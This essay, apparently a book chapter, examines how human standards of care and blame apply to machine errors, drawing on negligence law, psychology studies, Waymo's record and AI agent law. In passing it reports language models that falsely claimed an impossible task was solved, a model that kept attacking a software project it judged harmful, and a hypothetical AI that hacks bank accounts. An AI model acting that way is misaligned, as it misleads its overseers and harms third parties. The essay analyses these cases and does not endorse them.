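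Civil courts mostly stop after the first question. In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v Menlove*, a man's badly stacked hay caught fire after weeks of warnings and burned down his neighbour's cottages. *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a chapter of a legal casebook, reproduces the argument by the defendant's lawyer that a court should judge a man's prudence by his own faculties, not other people's. The court rejected this and held the defendant to the care a person of ordinary prudence would have taken. The cottages were lost whatever the defendant's faculties were, and a standard lowered to suit each defendant would have given the neighbour little protection.

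A yes to Hart's second question may not be enough for blame. A nurse who misreads a label minutes after hearing that her brother has died can still read, and she may have had time to look, but the error hardly shows anything bad about her. Greenberg, building on an objection by the legal scholar Andrew Simester, concludes that blame requires both that the person had the capacity and that her failure to use it showed some lack of goodwill. A nurse who misreads a label because she is browsing holidays on her phone meets both conditions.

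Greenberg makes the same objection to Joseph Raz, who explained differently why we are responsible for what slips our minds. In Raz's view, each of us has a "domain of secure competence", the things we can do easily and reliably. We are responsible when our powers of reasoning malfunction within that domain, unless something such as sleep or drugs has suspended them. Reading a clear label is well within a nurse's domain. We rarely need to ask where the limits of that domain are, because they are much the same as the limits of our own.

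### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned series of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome, when the failure is not due to chance (quoted in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for medical staff). In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), he divided errors into failures of execution and failures of planning, and separated both from violations, which are problems of motivation.

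A nurse who reaches for the right vial but picks up the one beside it has made a slip. If she forgets the second dose, that is a lapse. In both cases, she fails to do what she planned. In a mistake, she does what she planned, but the plan is bad. She may apply a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, such as giving an adult dose to a small teenager, or reason wrongly about a drug she has never used. If she skips a required check because the ward is busy, that is a violation. People blame violations most readily, but some are more excusable than others, such as when a nurse skips a check to reach a patient who has stopped breathing.

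Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argues that hospitals should not rely on blame. He describes a long tradition of tracing errors to failings such as forgetfulness or inattention in the nurse or surgeon who made them, and contrasts it with an approach that looks at the system in which people work. If two dangerous drugs come in nearly identical boxes, even a careful nurse will eventually confuse them, and sacking her does not change the boxes. So even when a person makes the error, inferring fault from it is less reliable than it feels. The 84% in the invented example depended on knowing how often attentive nurses misread the label, and managers looking for a culprit seldom know that.

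Reason's categories only partly fit learned systems, because he defines error by reference to a plan and an intended outcome. Leila's rejection looks most like a rule-based mistake, since a pattern that held among the agency's recruits did not hold for her. But a recruiter who followed such a rule would have adopted it at some point, perhaps for a reason, and could drop it after a conversation. The language models' behavior is harder to classify, because they worked out that an engineering problem was impossible and then reported it as solved. In a person, this could have been a slip of the pen or a lie, and we would decide which by asking what the person had been trying to do. It isn't clear that this question has an answer for the models.

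### Why the inference breaks down for learned systems

We know what the nurse would have seen by paying attention, because we have the same eyes and have read thousands of labels ourselves. We have no comparable experience of being a language model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models repeatedly failed certain families of questions about things like mugs and neon signs. An employer might reasonably doubt whether a job candidate who couldn't count mugs in a photograph could be trusted with the accounts, but it would be wrong to draw the same conclusion about a model that helps to prove theorems. The error also doesn't show that the model wasn't trying, since giving models more time to reason helped little with images.

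Many failures on easy questions do still suggest a poor model. The weakest model in that test failed most of the families and was presumably weaker at other things too. But a single failure that would be damning in a person is much weaker evidence about a model. In the invented figures, the clear label separates attentive nurses from careless ones because attentive nurses almost never misread it. A task that is easy for people may not separate good models from bad ones nearly as well.

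The inference also fails in the opposite direction, when an error looks excusable. Suppose the pneumonia network described earlier misses a faint shadow in an X-ray from Maryland. A radiologist who missed it would have a decent excuse, because faint shadows are hard to see. But the network may have given a low score because the image looked as though it came from Maryland, where few of its training images showed pneumonia. It would then tend to give other Maryland patients low scores too, including some whose pneumonia any doctor would spot. Because the error looks forgivable, nobody is likely to investigate it, yet the people who tested the network only on images from the original hospitals may well be at fault.

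Machine errors that look like ordinary human decisions are probably more dangerous than bizarre ones. IBM's engineers investigated after the "Toronto" error. But if the carrier's screener rejects an applicant with a gap in her employment, the rejection looks like an ordinary recruiter's caution, and the recruiter's manager might have made the same choice. In Tufekci's depression example, each rejection would also look normal on its own.

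People who know how learned systems work can make a different inference. An engineer who learns about the date format might correctly guess that most of the training records came from a single source. She can then trace the error to the agency and its template, and perhaps to a developer who never asked where the records came from. The usual questions about negligence then apply again, because the developer is a firm made up of people who could have asked.

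Someone who wants to hold machines to human standards may reply that none of this matters much, because giving the patient the wrong drug is bad whoever or whatever does it. Austin's essay supports this reply. He points out that when I blame someone for breaking a vase, I may mainly be expressing disapproval of the breaking or mainly holding him responsible for it. The first kind of blame can apply to a machine, as can the dispraise that Smart compared to grading apples.

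The reply is right about standards that concern results, but many of the standards we apply to people concern care, because nobody can promise never to err. The judge thought that Finney should have looked if he knew Watkins was in the bath, and hospitals tell nurses to check every label. Austin observes that we vary the amount of care we demand. We may accept inadvertence as an excuse for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. A person told to be more careful around babies can apply the instruction to situations nobody has listed. For a learned system, someone has to translate the instruction into a test the system must pass or a precaution its deployer must take.

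We can also learn quickly from excuses. Once we believe Finney's account, we have some reason to think he could safely run baths again, perhaps with a rule against talking to him while he does it. When a nurse explains that the boxes looked identical, we know to change the boxes. A language model can produce an explanation too, but the explanation may have little to do with what caused the error, so a hospital would have to test the system to learn what a nurse could explain in a sentence.

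### Losing trust after an error

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on how people's trust in an algorithm changes after they see it err, with between about 200 and 1,000 participants each. In some of them, participants predicted how well business-school applicants would do as students. They first saw predictions made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither, and learned how those predictions had turned out. They then chose whether their own pay would depend on the model's next predictions or a person's. Participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

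One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) summarises earlier research as showing that people abandon this assumption after an error and then use the machine too little. A human error is less of a shock because people expect other people to err. In the nurse example, we judge her severely because the task was easy for a person, whereas users may judge a machine severely because they thought everything was easy for a machine.

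Later results partly support algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, but most of them had not seen the algorithm fail. Benedikt Berger and colleagues tested both situations in 2021. People relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared only after they had seen the adviser err, and it disappeared if the adviser was shown to improve with experience.

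When a person and a machine work together and fail, people may lose more trust in the person than in the machine. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked people to evaluate a technician who succeeded or failed. Among the 219 participants whose technician had AI support, failure lowered all three measures of trust in the technician but had no statistically detectable effect on trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so the result does not prove that the technician lost more trust than the AI.

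### Errors on tasks that people find easy

Dietvorst's experiments involved forecasts, where everyone makes errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, came closer to testing reactions to non-human errors. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, the simplest with three boxes in a row. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were the simplest ones for some participants and the most complex for others.

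Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The rules gave them reason to bid what the chance was worth to them. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and the others bid 25, but this difference was not statistically significant and was smaller than the researchers had predicted.

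The bids also show that people use this kind of evidence only roughly. A participant who expected to do as well as the demonstration, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual bids differed by only 6 cents, not 20. The smaller difference is partly reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and could not be sure of doing it well.

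Errors on easy tasks did lower what participants said they expected from AI, even though they did not significantly lower the bids. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) also found, in laboratory experiments, that people treated an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence about its general ability, which could lead them to make poor decisions about using it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, equally unhelpful answers lowered trust more when they were less like what a parent would have expected from a person.

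People seem to make the nurse inference about machines, at least when they form an opinion. Anthis and colleagues suggest why that inference may not always change what people do. Users may care mainly about whether they can tell what a tool is good at, and a tool doesn't have to resemble a person for that. People accept calculators that are far better than us at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, the failures followed a rule that participants could easily learn. The date-format error would have been a harder test, because no applicant or recruiter could have guessed the rule.

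These experiments measured trust and willingness to use a tool. Someone might stop using a machine without blaming it, as she might stop using a blunt knife. She might also keep using the machine and be furious with the company that sold it.

### From one machine to all of them

People also hold one machine's failure against others. In 2023, Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung reported 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants in all, about errors in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Reading about an algorithm's error made participants doubt a different algorithm elsewhere more than reading about an official's error made them doubt another official. Longoni and her colleagues traced this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are.

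Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis found something similar for moral wrongs, though less consistently. In their first experiment, with 720 people, a misbehaving chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots in general about as much as a misbehaving human assistant damaged that of human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, they named the wrongdoer and called it simply an AI or a human. The misbehavior then no longer damaged the reputation of other humans, but it still damaged that of other AIs.

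Language models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, so one model's failure is some evidence about the next. Judging one system by another's failure is therefore not necessarily prejudice. A screener's failure at one customer-service centre would be strong evidence about other centres that had bought the same screener. The inference is weaker between a screener that adds up weights and a chatbot, because they have little in common except that people call both AI.

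### Who gets the blame

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to assign blame in a version of the trolley problem set in a mine. Four miners are in a runaway train, and a repairman or a repair robot can save them by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one other miner. Across two experiments, roughly 300 participants expected the robot more than the man to divert the train, and blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. Takanori Komatsu, Malle and Matthias Scheutz later found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act. This may be because people sympathize with a person who can't bring himself to kill somebody, but don't extend that sympathy to robots.

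In a 2021 book, *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues compared judgments of people and machines across some 80 situations. Several thousand Americans read about a harmful or offensive act involving either a person or a machine, assigned at random. How wrong they thought the act was depended heavily on intention when a person had done it, and mostly on the harm when a machine had. This is close to what Strawson's theory would predict, because people can excuse an accidental harm by showing that they meant well, and a machine has no intentions that could excuse it.

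When a human and a machine both err, the human tends to get more of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues ran several studies in 2020, with hundreds of participants, about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one driver had erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient about defects in automated cars.

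Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies of how people judge AI agents, with online participants in Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. About a quarter of their explanations mentioned intention or foresight, and so went beyond saying that the AI had caused the harm.

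In the next study, blame depended on who had chosen the crime. When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts, the user was rated 87 for blame and the AI 47. When the AI chose the hacking itself, it made little difference whether it had also chosen the goal of getting money. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Each party's average blame rating appears below.

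| What the party did | If it was a person | If it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as a way to get money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed people more than AIs for every one of these acts, and the gap was widest for carrying out an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants think a person can refuse an order but see an AI as more or less compelled to obey. Whether the agent could have refused is Hart's question about capacity. Being compelled is also one of Strawson's excuses, and participants seem to have granted it to the AI although no one offered it.

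Other results are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, one in which they blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and one by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision. The differences may come from what people expect in each setting and how independent the machine seems. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes an experiment in which people blamed a robot with no autonomy about as much as they blamed the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed a person.

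The hacking AI did not make an error in Reason's sense, because it carried out its plan successfully. The experiment is therefore more relevant to cases like Mythos 5 and the software project than to Leila's. Malle's robot faced a dilemma that a human would find agonizing, and Awad's cars failed in ways that human drivers do. A direct test would keep the harm the same and vary only whether a person could have made the error. For example, researchers could describe one screener that rejected Leila for the gap in her employment and another that rejected her for her date format, then ask participants how much blame each screener, the carrier and the developer deserve.

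### From how people judge to how they should

None of these findings can settle who deserves blame, because most participants could be wrong, as most people have been about other moral questions. A rating of 74 for an AI also doesn't refute the view that AI systems are exempt, because participants may have been expressing disapproval of the hacking, which was one of Austin's two meanings of blame. The rating doesn't measure whether they would have resented the AI or thought it owed anyone an apology.

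The experiments can, however, show that some judgments are unreliable. In another of their studies, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but participants' average rating of his blame fell from 50 to 28. They rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. It is hard to see why the user should be less at fault because the software had two parts. A company that wanted to look less guilty could exploit this effect by describing its system as more complicated.

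Mentioning the developer had a similar effect. When the story added that the developer had skipped its safety tests, people judged the user less severely, even though the story also said he had left the AI unsupervised. Their judgments of the AI barely changed. The more lenient view of the user might be defensible, because a user can reasonably assume that a product on sale has passed some tests. To decide whether it is justified, we need an argument about what users owe to others, which an experiment cannot provide.

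Strawson's theory may not give findings about people's reactions to AI agents much more authority. He thought that our general readiness to resent and forgive is part of the framework of human life and needs no outside justification, but he also held that particular reactions could be out of place. He was writing about dealings between people, which are as old as humanity, whereas reactions to AI agents are a few years old and could easily change. Stedtler and Leventi add that even settled reactions can reflect power more than morality, since they may depend on who is expected to apologise. They cite a study in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants to sound female.

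Eight studies that Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported in 2022 bear on Tufekci's argument. Participants read about a company whose hiring discriminated against women. They were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were right about that, and a recruiter's contempt for the women would have been a further wrong. But they were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. The algorithm's lack of prejudice does not justify that, because the company had chosen the algorithm and the women had still lost the jobs.

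## Which standard a machine's conduct should meet

The parcel carrier could defend its screener by arguing that recruiters would have wronged more applicants. It couldn't prove this, because nobody knows how the people it rejected would have done. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in American cities, makes the same defence with much better figures, since American authorities collect reports of crashes whoever is driving. Driverless cars are therefore a good test of what we should require of a machine. There are at least four possible standards:

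- The competent-driver standard: in every kind of situation, the car copes at least as well as a competent person would.
- The total-harm standard: over the same distance, the cars cause less harm altogether than people do.
- The combined standard: the cars cope with every kind of situation and also cause less harm altogether.
- The machine standard: the cars meet requirements written for machines, such as recording data and recognising conditions they were not built for.

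### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers, or roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025 over the whole distance.

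Waymo did the calculation itself, but it compared its cars with people driving in the same areas, and it included crashes that were the other driver's fault. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

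The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, texting or in old cars. Some critics cited by Infobae think the figures mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A taxi firm that put sober, rested drivers in new cars would presumably also have fewer than 1,025 crashes, but nobody knows how many fewer. We also can't learn much about deaths from the figures, because Americans have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

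On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two incidents behind the order, in which three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures. After the ban, it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

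Auto.cz points out that Waymo's comparison, which shows 82% fewer injury crashes than usual, leaves out freeways. The figure is therefore no evidence of how safe the cars are there, although banning a driver with so few crashes may seem perverse.

### Applying the standards to the freeway ban

Under the total-harm standard, the construction-zone incidents don't count, because nobody was hurt. A regulator who relied only on that standard could not act until the cars had injured enough road workers to show up in the statistics.

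Under the competent-driver standard, even one incident is a reason to investigate. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May with police chasing it. He saw signs and flashing lights and felt the car speed up. A competent driver would have slowed down. Road workers standing behind rows of cones rely on drivers to know what the cones mean and slow down.

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for self-driving software. In September 2025, a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. The company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this an "edge case", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, but stopping for a school bus is one of the most familiar traffic rules to American drivers. The Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,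 manual traffic control* reports that federal regulators are now investigating many more such violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. One of the two recalls it describes followed a collision in which a car had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would usually remember that the officer was still there.

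The competent-driver standard becomes unreasonable if a single kind of failure is enough to take the cars off every road. People would drive instead, and by Waymo's figures they have more than five times as many injury crashes. California took the cars off the freeways, where they had repeatedly failed at something easy and had no comparable safety record, but left them on city streets, where their overall record is good. In effect, the state applied the combined standard to each type of road separately. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that the cars were safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

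### Careful and competent drivers in British law

Britain has put a version of the combined standard into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

Careful and competent driving is already the legal standard for people, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on changes to the law, had also considered comparing self-driving cars with a driver who never causes an accident, or requiring them to be safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to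 their consultation wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

*Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, June 2026) proposes ten principles for how self-driving cars should behave. Cars should, for example, anticipate hazards, obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and respond safely to the emergency services. Waymo's cars would have struggled to meet the last two in November. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because British fleets will be too small for reliable statistics for some time and a car's collision figures arrive only after it has been authorised. The department expects the roads to become safer overall if cars behave as careful and competent drivers do.

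That inference works fairly well for people. A British driving examiner watches a learner for about forty minutes and concludes that she can manage roads the test did not include. He needn't check that she knows what a row of cones means, because somebody who handles a busy roundabout well almost certainly does. He would have to check a learned system, which can fail at things people find easy even when it manages things they find hard. A behavioural test for self-driving cars therefore has to include situations too easy to be worth testing on a person. The department itself expects these cars to drive in ways that may "look and feel different" and may bring different risks.

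The Act also defines a traffic infraction by a car as anything that would be an offence if a person in control did it and nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts as an infraction, but offences that require proof of intention do not. This is close to what Smart called dispraise, because it applies a human rule to the car's conduct without treating the car as guilty.

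The Act divides responsibility between companies and the person in the car. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car driving safely and legally. If a car travels with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems on the journey. If somebody is in a position to take over, the Act calls her the "user-in-charge", and she commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. For example, she would not be committing an offence if the car ran a red light while she read a newspaper. A driver using a driver-assistance system, such as the one in the Tesla case that a Florida jury decided in 2025, has to keep watching the road.

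The user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive. If the car signals her to take over, she normally becomes responsible for the driving once the warning period ends. She loses her protection if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

Hardly any of this applies yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but its provisions on authorisation and the user-in-charge were not in force in June 2026. The consultation on the principles was due to close on 9 September, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October, the trade body techUK said in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would analyse the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement before the government can authorise any car.

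Britain's separate pilot scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened for applications on 22 May (Department for Transport, *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). But London's first robotaxi service did not use it. Its cars are licensed as ordinary private-hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026).

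### Rules written for machines

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. They are expected to come into force in January 2027, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers must show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", submit their safety procedures to audits, monitor the cars in use and record safety data. Human drivers face no such audits, but these rules make sense for a fleet running the same software, because a failure in one car could happen in any of them. The British draft has a similar rule that cars should drive themselves only within their design limits.

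Someone still has to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Engineers can certify a bridge without comparing it to a person, because people don't do a bridge's job. People do drive cars, so the obvious comparison is with the risk they already create. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (WAM, 2026) reports that the UN rules make this comparison too, requiring a car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Rules for machines can help regulators find non-human errors, but regulators still have to choose a human standard.

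### Sixty avoidable injuries

An invented example shows why the choice is hard. In a region with a million inhabitants, human drivers injure 1,000 people a year, and driverless cars would injure 180. Of those 180, 120 would be hurt in situations where a careful driver might also have failed, such as when a child runs out between parked cars. The other 60 would be hurt in situations that any careful driver would have handled safely.

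The case for the machines is that they would cause 820 fewer injuries a year than human drivers. If removing the 60 avoidable injuries takes two years, and the region keeps human drivers in the meantime, the delay would lead to 1,640 additional injuries.

Marta is one of the 60. A driverless car misread some cones and hit her on a footpath beside roadworks. She can say that any careful driver would have avoided hitting her. It is little comfort to her that other people were spared, because the benefit went to them. Similarly, a surgeon with an excellent record would still owe an explanation to a patient he had injured through a basic mistake.

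One reply is that the machines also reduced Marta's own risk. Before anyone knew who would be hurt, each inhabitant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being injured by a human driver, but only about 1 in 5,600 by a machine. Her chance of being one of the 60 was about 1 in 17,000. Choosing the machines was therefore in her interest at the time, though it turned out badly for her. The philosopher Johann Frick defended this way of judging risky policies in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). This approach explains why we can justify a vaccination programme to a child who suffers a rare reaction, even if she would never have caught the disease.

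This reply assumes that everyone's risk falls. Suppose 2,000 of the inhabitants are road workers. Human drivers used to injure four of them a year, but 40 of the 60 avoidable injuries the machines cause each year are to road workers. Their risk has risen from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, so we can't justify the change to them by saying it was in their interest. The regional total would still look excellent, and the figures for pedestrians might too.

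The British draft is meant to prevent this by having cars avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, wanted a stronger duty to take active steps to minimise risk rather than merely seek to minimise it. Either version is useful only if someone thinks to count road workers separately.

The reply also compares the machines only with human drivers. Suppose the developer could have prevented 50 of the 60 injuries by sending its cars around roadworks, which would have made journeys slightly longer. Marta had good reason to prefer 180 injuries to 1,000, but not to accept 180 when such a small change would have reduced the number to 130. Her complaint is that the developer didn't take this precaution, and the fact that 820 people were spared doesn't answer it. The complaint is stronger if the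 cars had misread cones before and the developer had left them on the same roads.

This favours the combined standard, with each half guiding a different decision. Total harm should carry most weight in deciding whether to let machines drive. Failures at things any competent person can do should determine where the machines may drive and what has to be fixed. A serious failure of that kind may still justify a wider ban if no one can confine it to certain roads or conditions.

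The carrier's screener does worse than Waymo's cars by this reasoning. Nobody knows whether it wrongs fewer applicants than recruiters would, and applicants who write their dates in words are in the same position as the road workers.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Marta would also want to know why the car hit her. A human driver might say only that she hadn't seen Marta, and people often accept that as an explanation, if not as an excuse. The British government left explainability out of its draft principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can handle it better.

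John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. When people explain their decisions, we accept answers about beliefs and aims without asking about neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions at a similar level. For example, saying that a car mistook a plastic bag for a child would be more useful than listing the weights in its network. Their proposal draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain behaviour by treating something as if it had beliefs and goals.

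In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people and that this matters for automated transport.

One good reason for this is that machine errors do not resemble human errors. A driver who blames low sun, like the nurse who blamed identical boxes, has told us most of what we need to know. We learn much less from "the car misread the cones". The car might misread them only at dusk, or whenever they stand on wet tarmac, so someone has to examine the sensors, the training data or the results of many tests. In both cases we want an explanation so that we can judge what happened and prevent it from happening again, but we need more information to do that when the error is a machine's.

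Zerilli and colleagues are still right that a technical account may be useless to the person affected. Marta may mainly want to know whether the company knew about the fault and why it kept the cars on that road. People can answer both questions without examining the inside of the network. Zerilli and colleagues also reasonably worry about setting the standard too high. If a regulator can rerun the incident thousands of times in simulation and confirm that a repair works, also requiring a full explanation could keep a safer car off the road.

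### Asking a model to act like a good professional

Anthropic has tried to give a human standard to the model itself, whereas car regulators apply their standards from outside. In January 2026, the company published a constitution for its Claude models, a document that describes how they should behave and that it uses to train them. When Claude is unsure how to act, it can start from what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from such a person.

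The constitution lists several of these differences. Claude often can't verify who it is dealing with or stop to consult a colleague, and many people try hard to trick it. Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so their mistakes can add up. Claude's abilities are superhuman in some respects and well below a professional's in others.

The test has the advantage of covering situations nobody has written a rule for. If Meta's support agent had applied the test of what a conscientious support worker would do, it might have required better proof before handing over the Obama White House's account. Some of the adjustments are also straightforward. For example, a professional who couldn't see callers' faces and knew that scammers called all day would check identity more carefully.

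Uneven abilities are harder to adjust for. A family doctor knows she isn't a heart surgeon and refers patients who need one. Her sense of her limits roughly follows what people find difficult and what she has trained for. A model that judged its limits the same way would take great care over a theorem and very little over counting mugs, even though it may be better at theorems. Even a detailed description of an ideal professional won't show where such a model is weak. The model needs a record of its own failures, which its developer has to compile by testing and keep up to date, since the weaknesses change from one model to the next.

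Errors that every copy of a model shares need a different adjustment. As with the ten employers who used one screener, the total harm may be no greater than if many people had made the decisions, but more of it falls on the same people. For example, a model that advises millions of clients might fail mostly with those who describe their problems in a regional dialect. A low overall error rate is not enough in that case. The deployer should also check the rate for such groups and give them another way to get advice. An advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can reach every copy.

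A model must also act on its conclusion about what a professional would do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often judged that continuing its attack on a software project would be harmful, but kept attacking when left to continue. The professional test therefore can't replace limits that the model has no power to override.

### The care expected of an agent

Lawyers have looked for a similar standard in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable or when the agent should ask for permission. Agency law has dealt with such questions about people for centuries, but it applies to software only by analogy, because a legal agent must agree to act for someone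 and it isn't clear that software can agree to anything.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to show the care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances, taking into account any special skills the agent has. If an AI agent is compared with other AI agents, a mistake that most models make could pass as normal care, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Human agents are the safer comparison. The rule on special skills could then raise the standard where a model can do more than a person. A human broker might have an excuse for not reading a thousand-page contract overnight, but a model that can read it in minutes would not.

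Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, will work on AI software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. A broker takes care partly because she could lose her licence, but a threat like that may not work on software. A standard of care for AI agents therefore has to influence the people who build and use them.

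Courts usually refuse to lower the standard of conduct for people who are less able to meet it, as in *Vaughan v Menlove*, and this may be a reason not to lower it for a model that can do less than a person. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, although she could not yet meet it. Learners instead face different rules about where they may drive and who must be with them. In Britain, they can use a motorway only with an approved instructor in a car with dual controls. Waymo is now in a similar position on American freeways, where it is continuing its tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

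## Who is responsible for a delegated decision

A recruiter who turned Leila down because she wrote her dates in words would fall short of any reasonable standard of care, and most people would blame him. When the screener turns her down for the same reason, everyone involved has an excuse. The developer tested the screener on workers whose records it had not used in training. The parcel carrier bought a product that had passed its tests, and the recruitment agency only pasted résumés into a template. If all these excuses are valid, the case is a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has caused a harm and it would be unfair to blame any person for it.

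### Matthias's argument from control

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. This view fits ordinary machines well, because the user can learn from the manual what the machine will do and so control it. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects candles to explode.

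Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning while people use it. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may have proof that waiting times will settle near the minimum in the long run, but it can't use that proof to predict where the lifts will be on a particular morning. Such a system learns by trial and error, so the mistake isn't a defect that a better engineer would have removed. Matthias concludes that neither makers nor users have enough control over failures like this to be responsible for them. He also thinks people will not give these machines up, so we must find some way to deal with this gap in responsibility, both legally and morally.

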